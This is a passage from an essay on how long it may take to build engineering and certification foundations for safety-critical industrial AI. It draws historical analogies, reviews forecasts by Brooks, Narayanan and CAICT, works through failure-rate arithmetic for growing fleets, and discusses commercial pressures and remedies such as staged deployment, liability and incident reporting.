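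Cryptography is another example. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares early codes, from before Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s and the public-key methods of the 1970s, to alchemy. Success in practice was especially poor evidence that a code was secure, because its users often didn't know that anyone had broken it. Industrial AI has a similar problem with rare failures, because a controller that will fail once in ten years looks the same for most of that time as one that never will.

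Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than their language suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods speed up work, and wrote, "Math for math's sake won't help." He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that a newcomer could learn from.

The history of steam power supports studying specific failures more than it supports either waiting for a general theory or building without research. Waiting for Carnot's theory would have delayed useful engines by a century and would not have made boilers safe. But steamboat owners ran boilers for decades without the experiments that would have explained the explosions, and about 2,500 people died on the western rivers between 1825 and the end of 1852. Once it had funding, a small team did those experiments in five years. By analogy, research on how trained networks fail may be worth more to a safety assessor than a general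 theory of why they succeed.

### Jordan and the missing discipline

Michael Jordan, a computer scientist and statistician at Berkeley, noted in a 2018 essay that people put up buildings and bridges before civil engineering existed, and that some collapsed with tragic results. He thinks society is now doing the same with large systems that combine data, machines and human decisions, and needs a new branch of engineering to build them well.

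Jordan's example comes from his wife's pregnancy. An ultrasound scan showed white spots on the baby's heart, and a geneticist told the couple that this raised the risk of Down's syndrome to one in 20. The only definite test carried about a one in 300 risk of killing the baby. Jordan found that the statistics came from a British study done a decade earlier on a lower-resolution machine, and he suspected that the newer machine was showing harmless noise. The geneticist then recalled that diagnoses had risen when the new machine arrived. No component had failed, but nobody was responsible for checking that a statistic from one machine still applied to another. This mismatch is a form of distribution shift.

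Jordan also cites chemical engineering, and its history suggests one way such a discipline can start. According to Distillations, Ernest Solvay's first soda plant exploded in 1861, and he took until 1869 to overcome problems with pressure and temperature. Under Britain's Alkali Act of 1863, inspectors visited soda works to monitor harmful emissions. LearnChemE recounts that one of them, George Davis, visited many plants and became convinced that industry needed a new kind of engineer who knew both chemistry and machinery. He gave his founding lectures on the subject in Manchester in 1887, 24 years after the Act. In this case, regulation helped to create the discipline by letting one person see inside many competing factories.

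### What the comparison cannot settle

All of these technologies succeeded. The list leaves out inventions that people abandoned because they never understood them well enough, so it makes building before the theory exists look safer than it was. Four or five cases would be too few to average even if chosen at random.

The dates are also uncertain, and the length of each interval depends on which ones are chosen. The foundations for steam took 112 years if the interval runs from Newcomen to Carnot, but only about 35 if it runs from the first practical high-pressure engines, around 1800, to the Franklin Institute's results. The National Academies committee dates one of the earliest trainable neural networks to 1957 and the modern surge to 2012, so at the end of 2026 the field will be 69 or 14 years old, depending on the starting date. Experts can also misdate older work. Shaw's slides place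 Coulomb's and Navier's work on the bending of beams in the early eighteenth century, but Coulomb was born in 1736 and Navier in 1785.

Accident counts vary as well. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia article, reports that boiler explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress passed the law. Langlois and colleagues' figures imply 388 deaths in all of 1851 and 1852, but they cover only the western rivers, which may explain part of the difference.

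Researchers today also have far better tools. They can run millions of simulated trials overnight and publish the results the same day, and AI now writes machine-checked proofs in volumes that would have taken the seL4 team centuries. These tools could shorten the intervals that depended on experiment and calculation. They would help less with those that depended on persuading owners, training inspectors or agreeing on rules, and present standards projects are slow for similar reasons.

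Companies also deploy new technology faster than they used to. Leveson wrote in 2004 that turning a technical discovery into a commercial product took about 30 years early in the twentieth century, but two or three years by then. Steamboat traffic took more than two decades to grow 19-fold, and in that time boilermakers learned from accidents on a fairly small number of boats. A software update can put the same fault into thousands of vehicles or plants in a day, so faster research may not reduce the harm done before researchers develop the theory.

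## Estimates of the time needed, set against commercial pressure

Sifakis has made the broadest case for new foundations, but he gives no date for them, writing only that there is "still a long way to go" before AI covers a wide range of uses. His caution is understandable, since nobody can schedule the discovery of, say, a coverage criterion for neural networks. But "a long way" could mean five years or fifty, so his view is hard to check.

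Most people who do give numbers are forecasting something else, namely how fast AI will spread through industry, with or without the foundations.

### Forecasts of slow spread

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and founded the robot maker iRobot, gives rules of thumb for each stage of a technology's development in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026). He allows ten to twenty years for a new research idea to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Well-engineered software then typically needs twenty years or more to spread, hardware needs longer, and reshaping the economy takes more than fifty years. His example is the driverless car. In 1987 he first heard a talk about one driving on a freeway near Munich, and in 2012 he rode in a forerunner of the Waymo cars. In 2026 he still found the driverless fleet tiny compared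 with the number of ordinary cars in San Francisco.

On this scale, a coverage criterion devised this year would reach a solid demonstration between 2036 and 2046, and factories later.

Brooks has plenty of cases to support him, including some that involve no hardware. He told Newsweek, in *The Myth Buster*, that the internet's move to a new address system was meant to take two years from 2001, but more than half of traffic still used the old one in 2024. When a reader of his blog asked whether such cycles are getting shorter, he replied that everybody makes the mistake of thinking this time is different. That is a fair warning but a weak argument that they are not. In slides for a World Bank conference, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives a figure of 40 percent of American adults using generative AI, a far faster uptake than twenty years, though he puts its share of working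 hours at only 0.5 to 3.5 percent. People can try a chatbot in a minute, but a plant has to change its procedures to adopt AI.

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built a general forecast on that distinction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The paper separates inventing a method, turning it into a product, and getting people to adopt it, and argues that each step has its own speed limit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect large economic effects to take decades. They call this their median outcome but attach no probabilities to it. One of their reasons is safety. Prospect cites their work on hospital software that is meant to predict sepsis but often fails in real use.

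The steps also delay each other. Narayanan argues in slides that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so slow adoption slows invention too. The reactor controller's designers, for example, can learn about odd catalysts and fouled cooling jackets only from plants that run it, but plant owners are waiting for evidence before they run it.

*Lab vs. Life*, from Second Thoughts, reports the argument that an AI with superhuman coding skills may have developed general abilities that let it advance in other fields without much feedback from the world. Such an AI might well design a better controller, but skill alone could not show an assessor how often the controller fails, because that depends on facts about industrial plants.

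*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to the essay, accepts that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical work, which is the point that matters for industry, but objects to using this to play down AI's impact in general. Narayanan later qualified the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a conference talk, saying it holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself.

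### Forecasts of fast progress

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, gives the shortest estimate for industry. In March 2026 it forecast that manufacturers could, within three to five years, have systems that combine large models trained on industrial knowledge, digital twins (detailed simulations updated with data from a plant's sensors), and software agents that plan and act.

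CAICT gives an example of how this would work. A dispatcher at a petrochemical plant asks for the plan that uses the least energy over the next four hours while keeping the product within specification. Agents generate several sets of control settings. The digital twin runs each set through equations for the chemical reactions and rejects any that would spoil the product or approach a safety limit. An engineer then approves the best set before it goes to the plant's control system.

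This is an advisory use because an engineer signs off on the plan, and the check relies on chemistry that people already understand, so three to five years seems plausible at well-equipped plants. The same document also describes factories that run in the dark with almost nobody inside, but its final chapter is much more cautious about getting there. It reports that leading firms already use AI in 45 to 70 percent of the applications where they could, but mostly for isolated jobs such as quality inspection. The obstacles include old machines with closed control systems and uncertainty about who pays when an autonomous decision causes a loss. CAICT describes the whole transition as requiring long exploration and persistence.

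Others expect AI to shorten the research. Their best evidence in this field is the 123 software libraries for which Claude wrote security proofs, and the verification tool that two researchers built with Claude in two months. Expectations inside AI companies are higher still. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, 58 percent of Anthropic's staff expect Claude to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2027, and he thinks the figure should have been above 95 percent. Staff know their company's unreleased models well, but they also have motives for believing in them. Even if they are right, such a discovery might not make it any easier to certify a braking system.

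### How earlier forecasts turned out

Driverless cars have the best-documented record of predictions. Several companies promised fully autonomous cars by 2020, and Sifakis calls those predictions completely wrong. He is right about cars that can drive anywhere, but Waymo opened its first driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix that year. The companies overestimated the range of conditions the cars could handle by then, but the technology had not failed.

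Brooks is unusual in having published dated forecasts in January 2018 and scored them every year since. The table includes some of his.

| Forecast | Made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla robotaxis on the road within a year (Elon Musk) | April 2019 | In July 2026 a person still rode in each car or followed it, according to Brooks |
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities, no earlier than 2025 (Brooks) | January 2018 | Waymo served five in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026 |
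| The next big idea in AI after deep learning, between 2023 and 2027 (Brooks) | January 2018 | Large language models, widely accepted as such in 2023 |
| A robot that helps old people wash, use the toilet and get out of bed, no earlier than 2028 (Brooks) | January 2018 | No solid demonstration of even one of these tasks by July 2026 |
| AI has reached a plateau (Sifakis) | March 2025 | Large advances in mathematics, programming and finding security flaws since then |

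In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks concludes that he was "a little too optimistic" overall. His method deserves some scepticism, because most of his forecasts say that something will happen no earlier than a given year, which can prove wrong only if progress is fast, and because he decides what counts as having happened. He gave 2032 as the earliest date for a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points, even within a limited area. Many Waymo passengers would say they already have one, but Brooks (2026) points out in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that remote staff and gig workers still help the cars, so the service is less than companies promised.

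He admits to one large surprise in the other direction. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times when he made his list and 582 times eight years later, growth of 38 percent a year. So complicated hardware can spread quickly, at least when one company builds it, operates it and is its own biggest customer.

The sceptics' clearest mistake was Sifakis's claim in March 2025 that all the signs pointed to a plateau in AI. Progress since then has contradicted the claim, and he seems to have dropped it. An article that a Chinese university reprinted in May 2026 repeats much of the earlier essay, including the setbacks of driverless cars, but there Sifakis says only that AI is "still in its infancy". In October he told Wu that groups of AI agents may be better than people at finding weaknesses in complex digital systems. His 2025 sentence also said that AI had yet to affect the real economy, which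 has held up better for factories than for software.

Forecasters have tended to expect too much of machines that must deal with people and weather, and at least one, Sifakis, expected too little of systems that work on text, code and mathematics. Industrial AI needs progress on both, so neither pattern of error necessarily applies to it.

### Which parts of the work AI can speed up

| Work | What AI can shorten | What still takes time |
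|---|---|---|
| Proofs and counterexamples | The search, from years to days in some cases | Deciding what to prove |
| Code and tools | Writing, testing and repair | Confirming that the code suits the actual plant |
| Simulation | Building scenes, choosing cases, running millions of trials | Staging real trials to show that the simulator is accurate |
| Literature and records | Reading, sorting and comparing | Collecting data that nobody recorded |
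| Hours in operation | The number needed, if other evidence is strong | Running the machines |
| Standards | Drafts and replies to comments | Getting companies, regulators and unions to agree |
| Accident records | Spotting a pattern after few cases | Waiting for the cases |

The slow rows soon dominate. Suppose a project to certify a learned controller takes twelve years, of which six go on research, proofs, code and simulation, and six on operation and standards. If AI makes the first part k times faster, the total is

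6 + 6/k years.

A tenfold speed-up cuts the project to 6.6 years, and a hundredfold one to 6.06. This is an example of Amdahl's law. Once the fast part is fast enough, speeding it up further hardly shortens the whole project. The equal split is an assumption, and a team that collected operating hours while a committee worked on its draft would finish sooner.

The rows also affect one another, which is the best reason to think the total could shrink further. In the conservative Bayesian calculation for road testing, raising the assessor's starting confidence in the car from 50 to 90 percent cut the clean miles required from 273 million to 69 million. If AI-written proofs and better simulators could justify that rise, they would save 204 million miles, or about a year of driving at the four million miles a week that Waymo was covering in spring 2026. Proofs of a simple monitor could save even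 more, because engineers could then retrain the network behind it without restarting the count.

But AI will probably also speed up the release of new products. A company that can write, simulate and ship a new controller in a month has more versions in service and less experience with each.

### A fleet that doubles every year

Showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour takes about 300 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, or 34 years for 1,000 machines running continuously. A fleet that starts at 1,000 machines and doubles every year would need much less time.

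| Year | Machines | Hours that year | Total hours | Rate shown, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 8.8 million | 8.8 million | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 2,000 | 18 million | 26 million | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 4,000 | 35 million | 61 million | 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 8,000 | 70 million | 131 million | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 | 16,000 | 140 million | 272 million | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

The fleet passes 300 million hours about five weeks into the sixth year. If each machine runs a third of the time, roughly as Waymo's cars seem to, reaching that total still takes only about six and a half years. Slower growth has a larger effect. At the Falcon 9's rate of 38 percent a year, it takes a little over eight years.

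Software updates affect these estimates most, because all the figures assume that the software stays the same or that somebody can show the changes did no harm. If a new version comes out every two months and resets the count, each version in the fifth year collects only 23 million hours, enough to support a rate 13 times the target. A fleet would need about 205,000 machines to collect 300 million hours between updates, and would reach that size in the ninth year if it doubled every year.

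The total also has to be free of dangerous failures. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷ per hour, ten times the target, the first failure would come after about 13 months on average, and the fleet would have had about 27 failures by the end of the fifth year. The company would learn early that it had missed the target, but only by exposing people to the machines.

### How commercial pressure acts

Even a company acting in good faith has several reasons to release a controller before the evidence is available.

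One commercial pressure is the advantage of being first. A plant keeps its control system for decades, so the supplier that installs one early may keep the customer for that long. Sifakis sees the same pressure on a much larger scale among the big technology companies. He describes their spending on ever larger models as a "blitzkrieg" meant to drive out rivals that cannot match it, and as a business strategy disguised as science. He offers little evidence that this is their intent, and the models have improved more than he expected, so the spending has had more scientific value than he allows. He is still right that some rivals cannot afford to compete.

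Being first can also go badly. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and Brooks notes that Cruise was not entirely open about its safety problems. General Motors suspended the service late that year and closed it in December 2024.

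Investors also work on shorter timescales than researchers. A venture fund usually has to return its investors' money within about ten years, the low end of Brooks's range for a new idea to reach a solid demonstration. Discounting adds to the pressure for quick results. To an investor who wants 15 percent a year, $100 that arrives in five years is worth about $50 today, and $100 that arrives in fifteen years is worth about $12. A quick product with modest guarantees can therefore attract four times as much money as a slow one that eventually earns the same.

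Investors then copy one another. Brooks compares investors and researchers to five-year-olds playing soccer, who all run to the ball. He worries that the rush to language models has pulled people away from many other lines of work that were close to succeeding. Work on coverage criteria and simulator validation was never likely to attract many investors or researchers.

The most serious problem is that other people bear part of the harm. Suppose a learned controller saves a chemical company $2 million a year but adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a release that would do $3 billion of damage. The expected damage is $3 million a year, which is more than the savings. But if the company has only $500 million to lose before it goes bankrupt, its own expected loss is $0.5 million a year. It comes out $1.5 million ahead, so a careful manager who looked only at the company's accounts would install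 the controller. Robotaxis place smaller burdens on others. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars, and Brooks objects that this makes police and firefighters compensate for what the cars cannot do.

Governments add to the pressure when they treat AI as a contest. CAICT ties its forecast to China's goal of reaching the middle rank of the world's manufacturing powers by 2035. Sifakis, who directs a research institute at a Chinese university, complains that the United States and the European Union cannot agree on regulation, yet he urges China to take the lead in industrial AI. He hopes China would use that lead to press for sensible rules, but other countries could just as easily respond by loosening theirs.

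### What commerce pays for

Commercial pressure has also produced much of the evidence used in this debate. Alphabet paid for the 271 million driverless miles that make Waymo's injury record convincing. Collins Aerospace supplied realistic problems to the verification competition because it wants to sell learned components for aircraft. Intel expanded its use of formal proof after the Pentium flaw.

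Field use can also make machines reliable in ways that laboratory work doesn't. After the Fukushima reactors melted down in 2011, iRobot's machines entered areas that people could not. Brooks says this was possible because 6,500 of the company's robots had already been used in war zones.

Safety can be a selling point too. Brooks expects the main competition over language models in the next ten years to be about boxing them in, since companies that can control their models will have products that customers can use. He also thinks how often people have to step in will decide whether robotaxis make money, which gives Waymo a good reason to reduce interventions. More generally, the New Lines Institute argues in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* that the difficulty of using machine learning in safety-critical work sharply limits what it can earn. A company that solved the problem would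 open a large market.

These incentives lead companies to improve their own products, but give them little reason to produce knowledge that competitors could use. Waymo has a strong reason to learn how its cars confuse cones with other objects, but little reason to pay for a coverage criterion that would help every other car maker. Companies also don't gain by publishing their near misses, as the robotaxi firms' silence about their remote staff suggests. The market is therefore less likely to supply shared methods and shared failure data than other parts of the foundations.

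The New Lines Institute proposes that the US government spend $1.5 billion over five years on safety-critical neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic, and $80 million to $100 million over five years on a research institute devoted to one application. The larger sum is $300 million a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together reported roughly $400 billion of capital spending for 2025, or more than $300 million every seven hours, much of it on data centres for AI.

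The comparison is a little unfair, because most of the $400 billion buys chips and buildings, while research on assurance mainly needs people. $300 million a year would employ 1,000 researchers at $300,000 each. It is also about twenty times the yearly budget of KI-Absicherung, the German car industry's project on pedestrian detection. That much money could change the field. The proposal's weakness is that it commits so much to one approach, when the strongest results so far have come from verified monitors, physical backups and large fleets.

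### Remedies

Public programmes make most sense for work that companies won't pay for, such as common scenario libraries, staged trials that test simulators, and experiments on how trained networks fail. They also need to last, because a three-year project ends long before anyone could know whether its methods made certification easier. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks argues for steady funding, citing a contribution he made to robotics 40 years ago that took 30 years to become practical.

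Staged deployment means letting a fleet grow only as fast as its record allows. By the 3/λ rule, if a fleet has run T hours without a dangerous failure, its failure rate is below 3/T. If it runs another H hours in the next year, at most 3H/T failures are expected that year. When a fleet doubles yearly, each year's hours are about equal to all the earlier hours together, so the limit settles at about three. If the fleet grew tenfold each year, the limit would be about 27. A regulator could therefore cap the harm at each stage by capping growth, without any theory of why the network works.

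The rule does not cover the first year, when there is no record to rely on, so the first machines need a human supervisor or a simple trip system. It also fails if updates reset the count. In a related proposal, the New Lines Institute wants the US standards agency to consider whether civilian systems need "autonomy readiness levels" that rate how well a system copes when its circumstances change.

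Sifakis opposes slowing AI development, but he wants developers to be liable and regulators to be independent. He explained his position to Wu in October 2026, at the launch of a robotaxi research project by the Chinese ride-hailing company Cao Cao Mobility. If a system is not safe enough, he said, nobody should use it, and if it does harm, its developers and manufacturers must answer for it. They should not avoid responsibility by saying that the system acted on its own or was too clever to predict. He finds it unacceptable for the people who build a system to judge whether it is safe, and he rejects assessment bodies set up by AI companies. He also suspects that some companies advertise their agents' hacking abilities to put pressure on governments.

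His opposition to slowing development is consistent with the rest of his position only if development and use are separate, so that research can go at full speed while unproven systems stay out of service. But some of the evidence comes only from use, so a strict ban on unproven systems would also slow work on the foundations. Staged deployment is probably the practical way to do what he wants, though he does not put it that way.

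Liability would correct part of the chemical company's calculation. It works best for frequent, traceable harm, such as a robotaxi hitting a cyclist. It works less well for a rare disaster that costs more than the company owns, because a firm with $500 million cannot pay most of a $3 billion judgment. Compulsory insurance would help, since an insurer facing the full loss would ask for evidence before setting a price. But like any other assessor, the insurer would struggle to judge a failure rate that nobody has measured.

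Independent inspectors alone do not solve that problem either, because they need criteria to apply, as the 1838 steamboat law showed. Regulators of industrial AI are better placed, because they can ask for information that requires no new theory. They could require companies to report operating hours for each software version, every intervention by a monitor or a person, and the results of rerunning old failures after each update.
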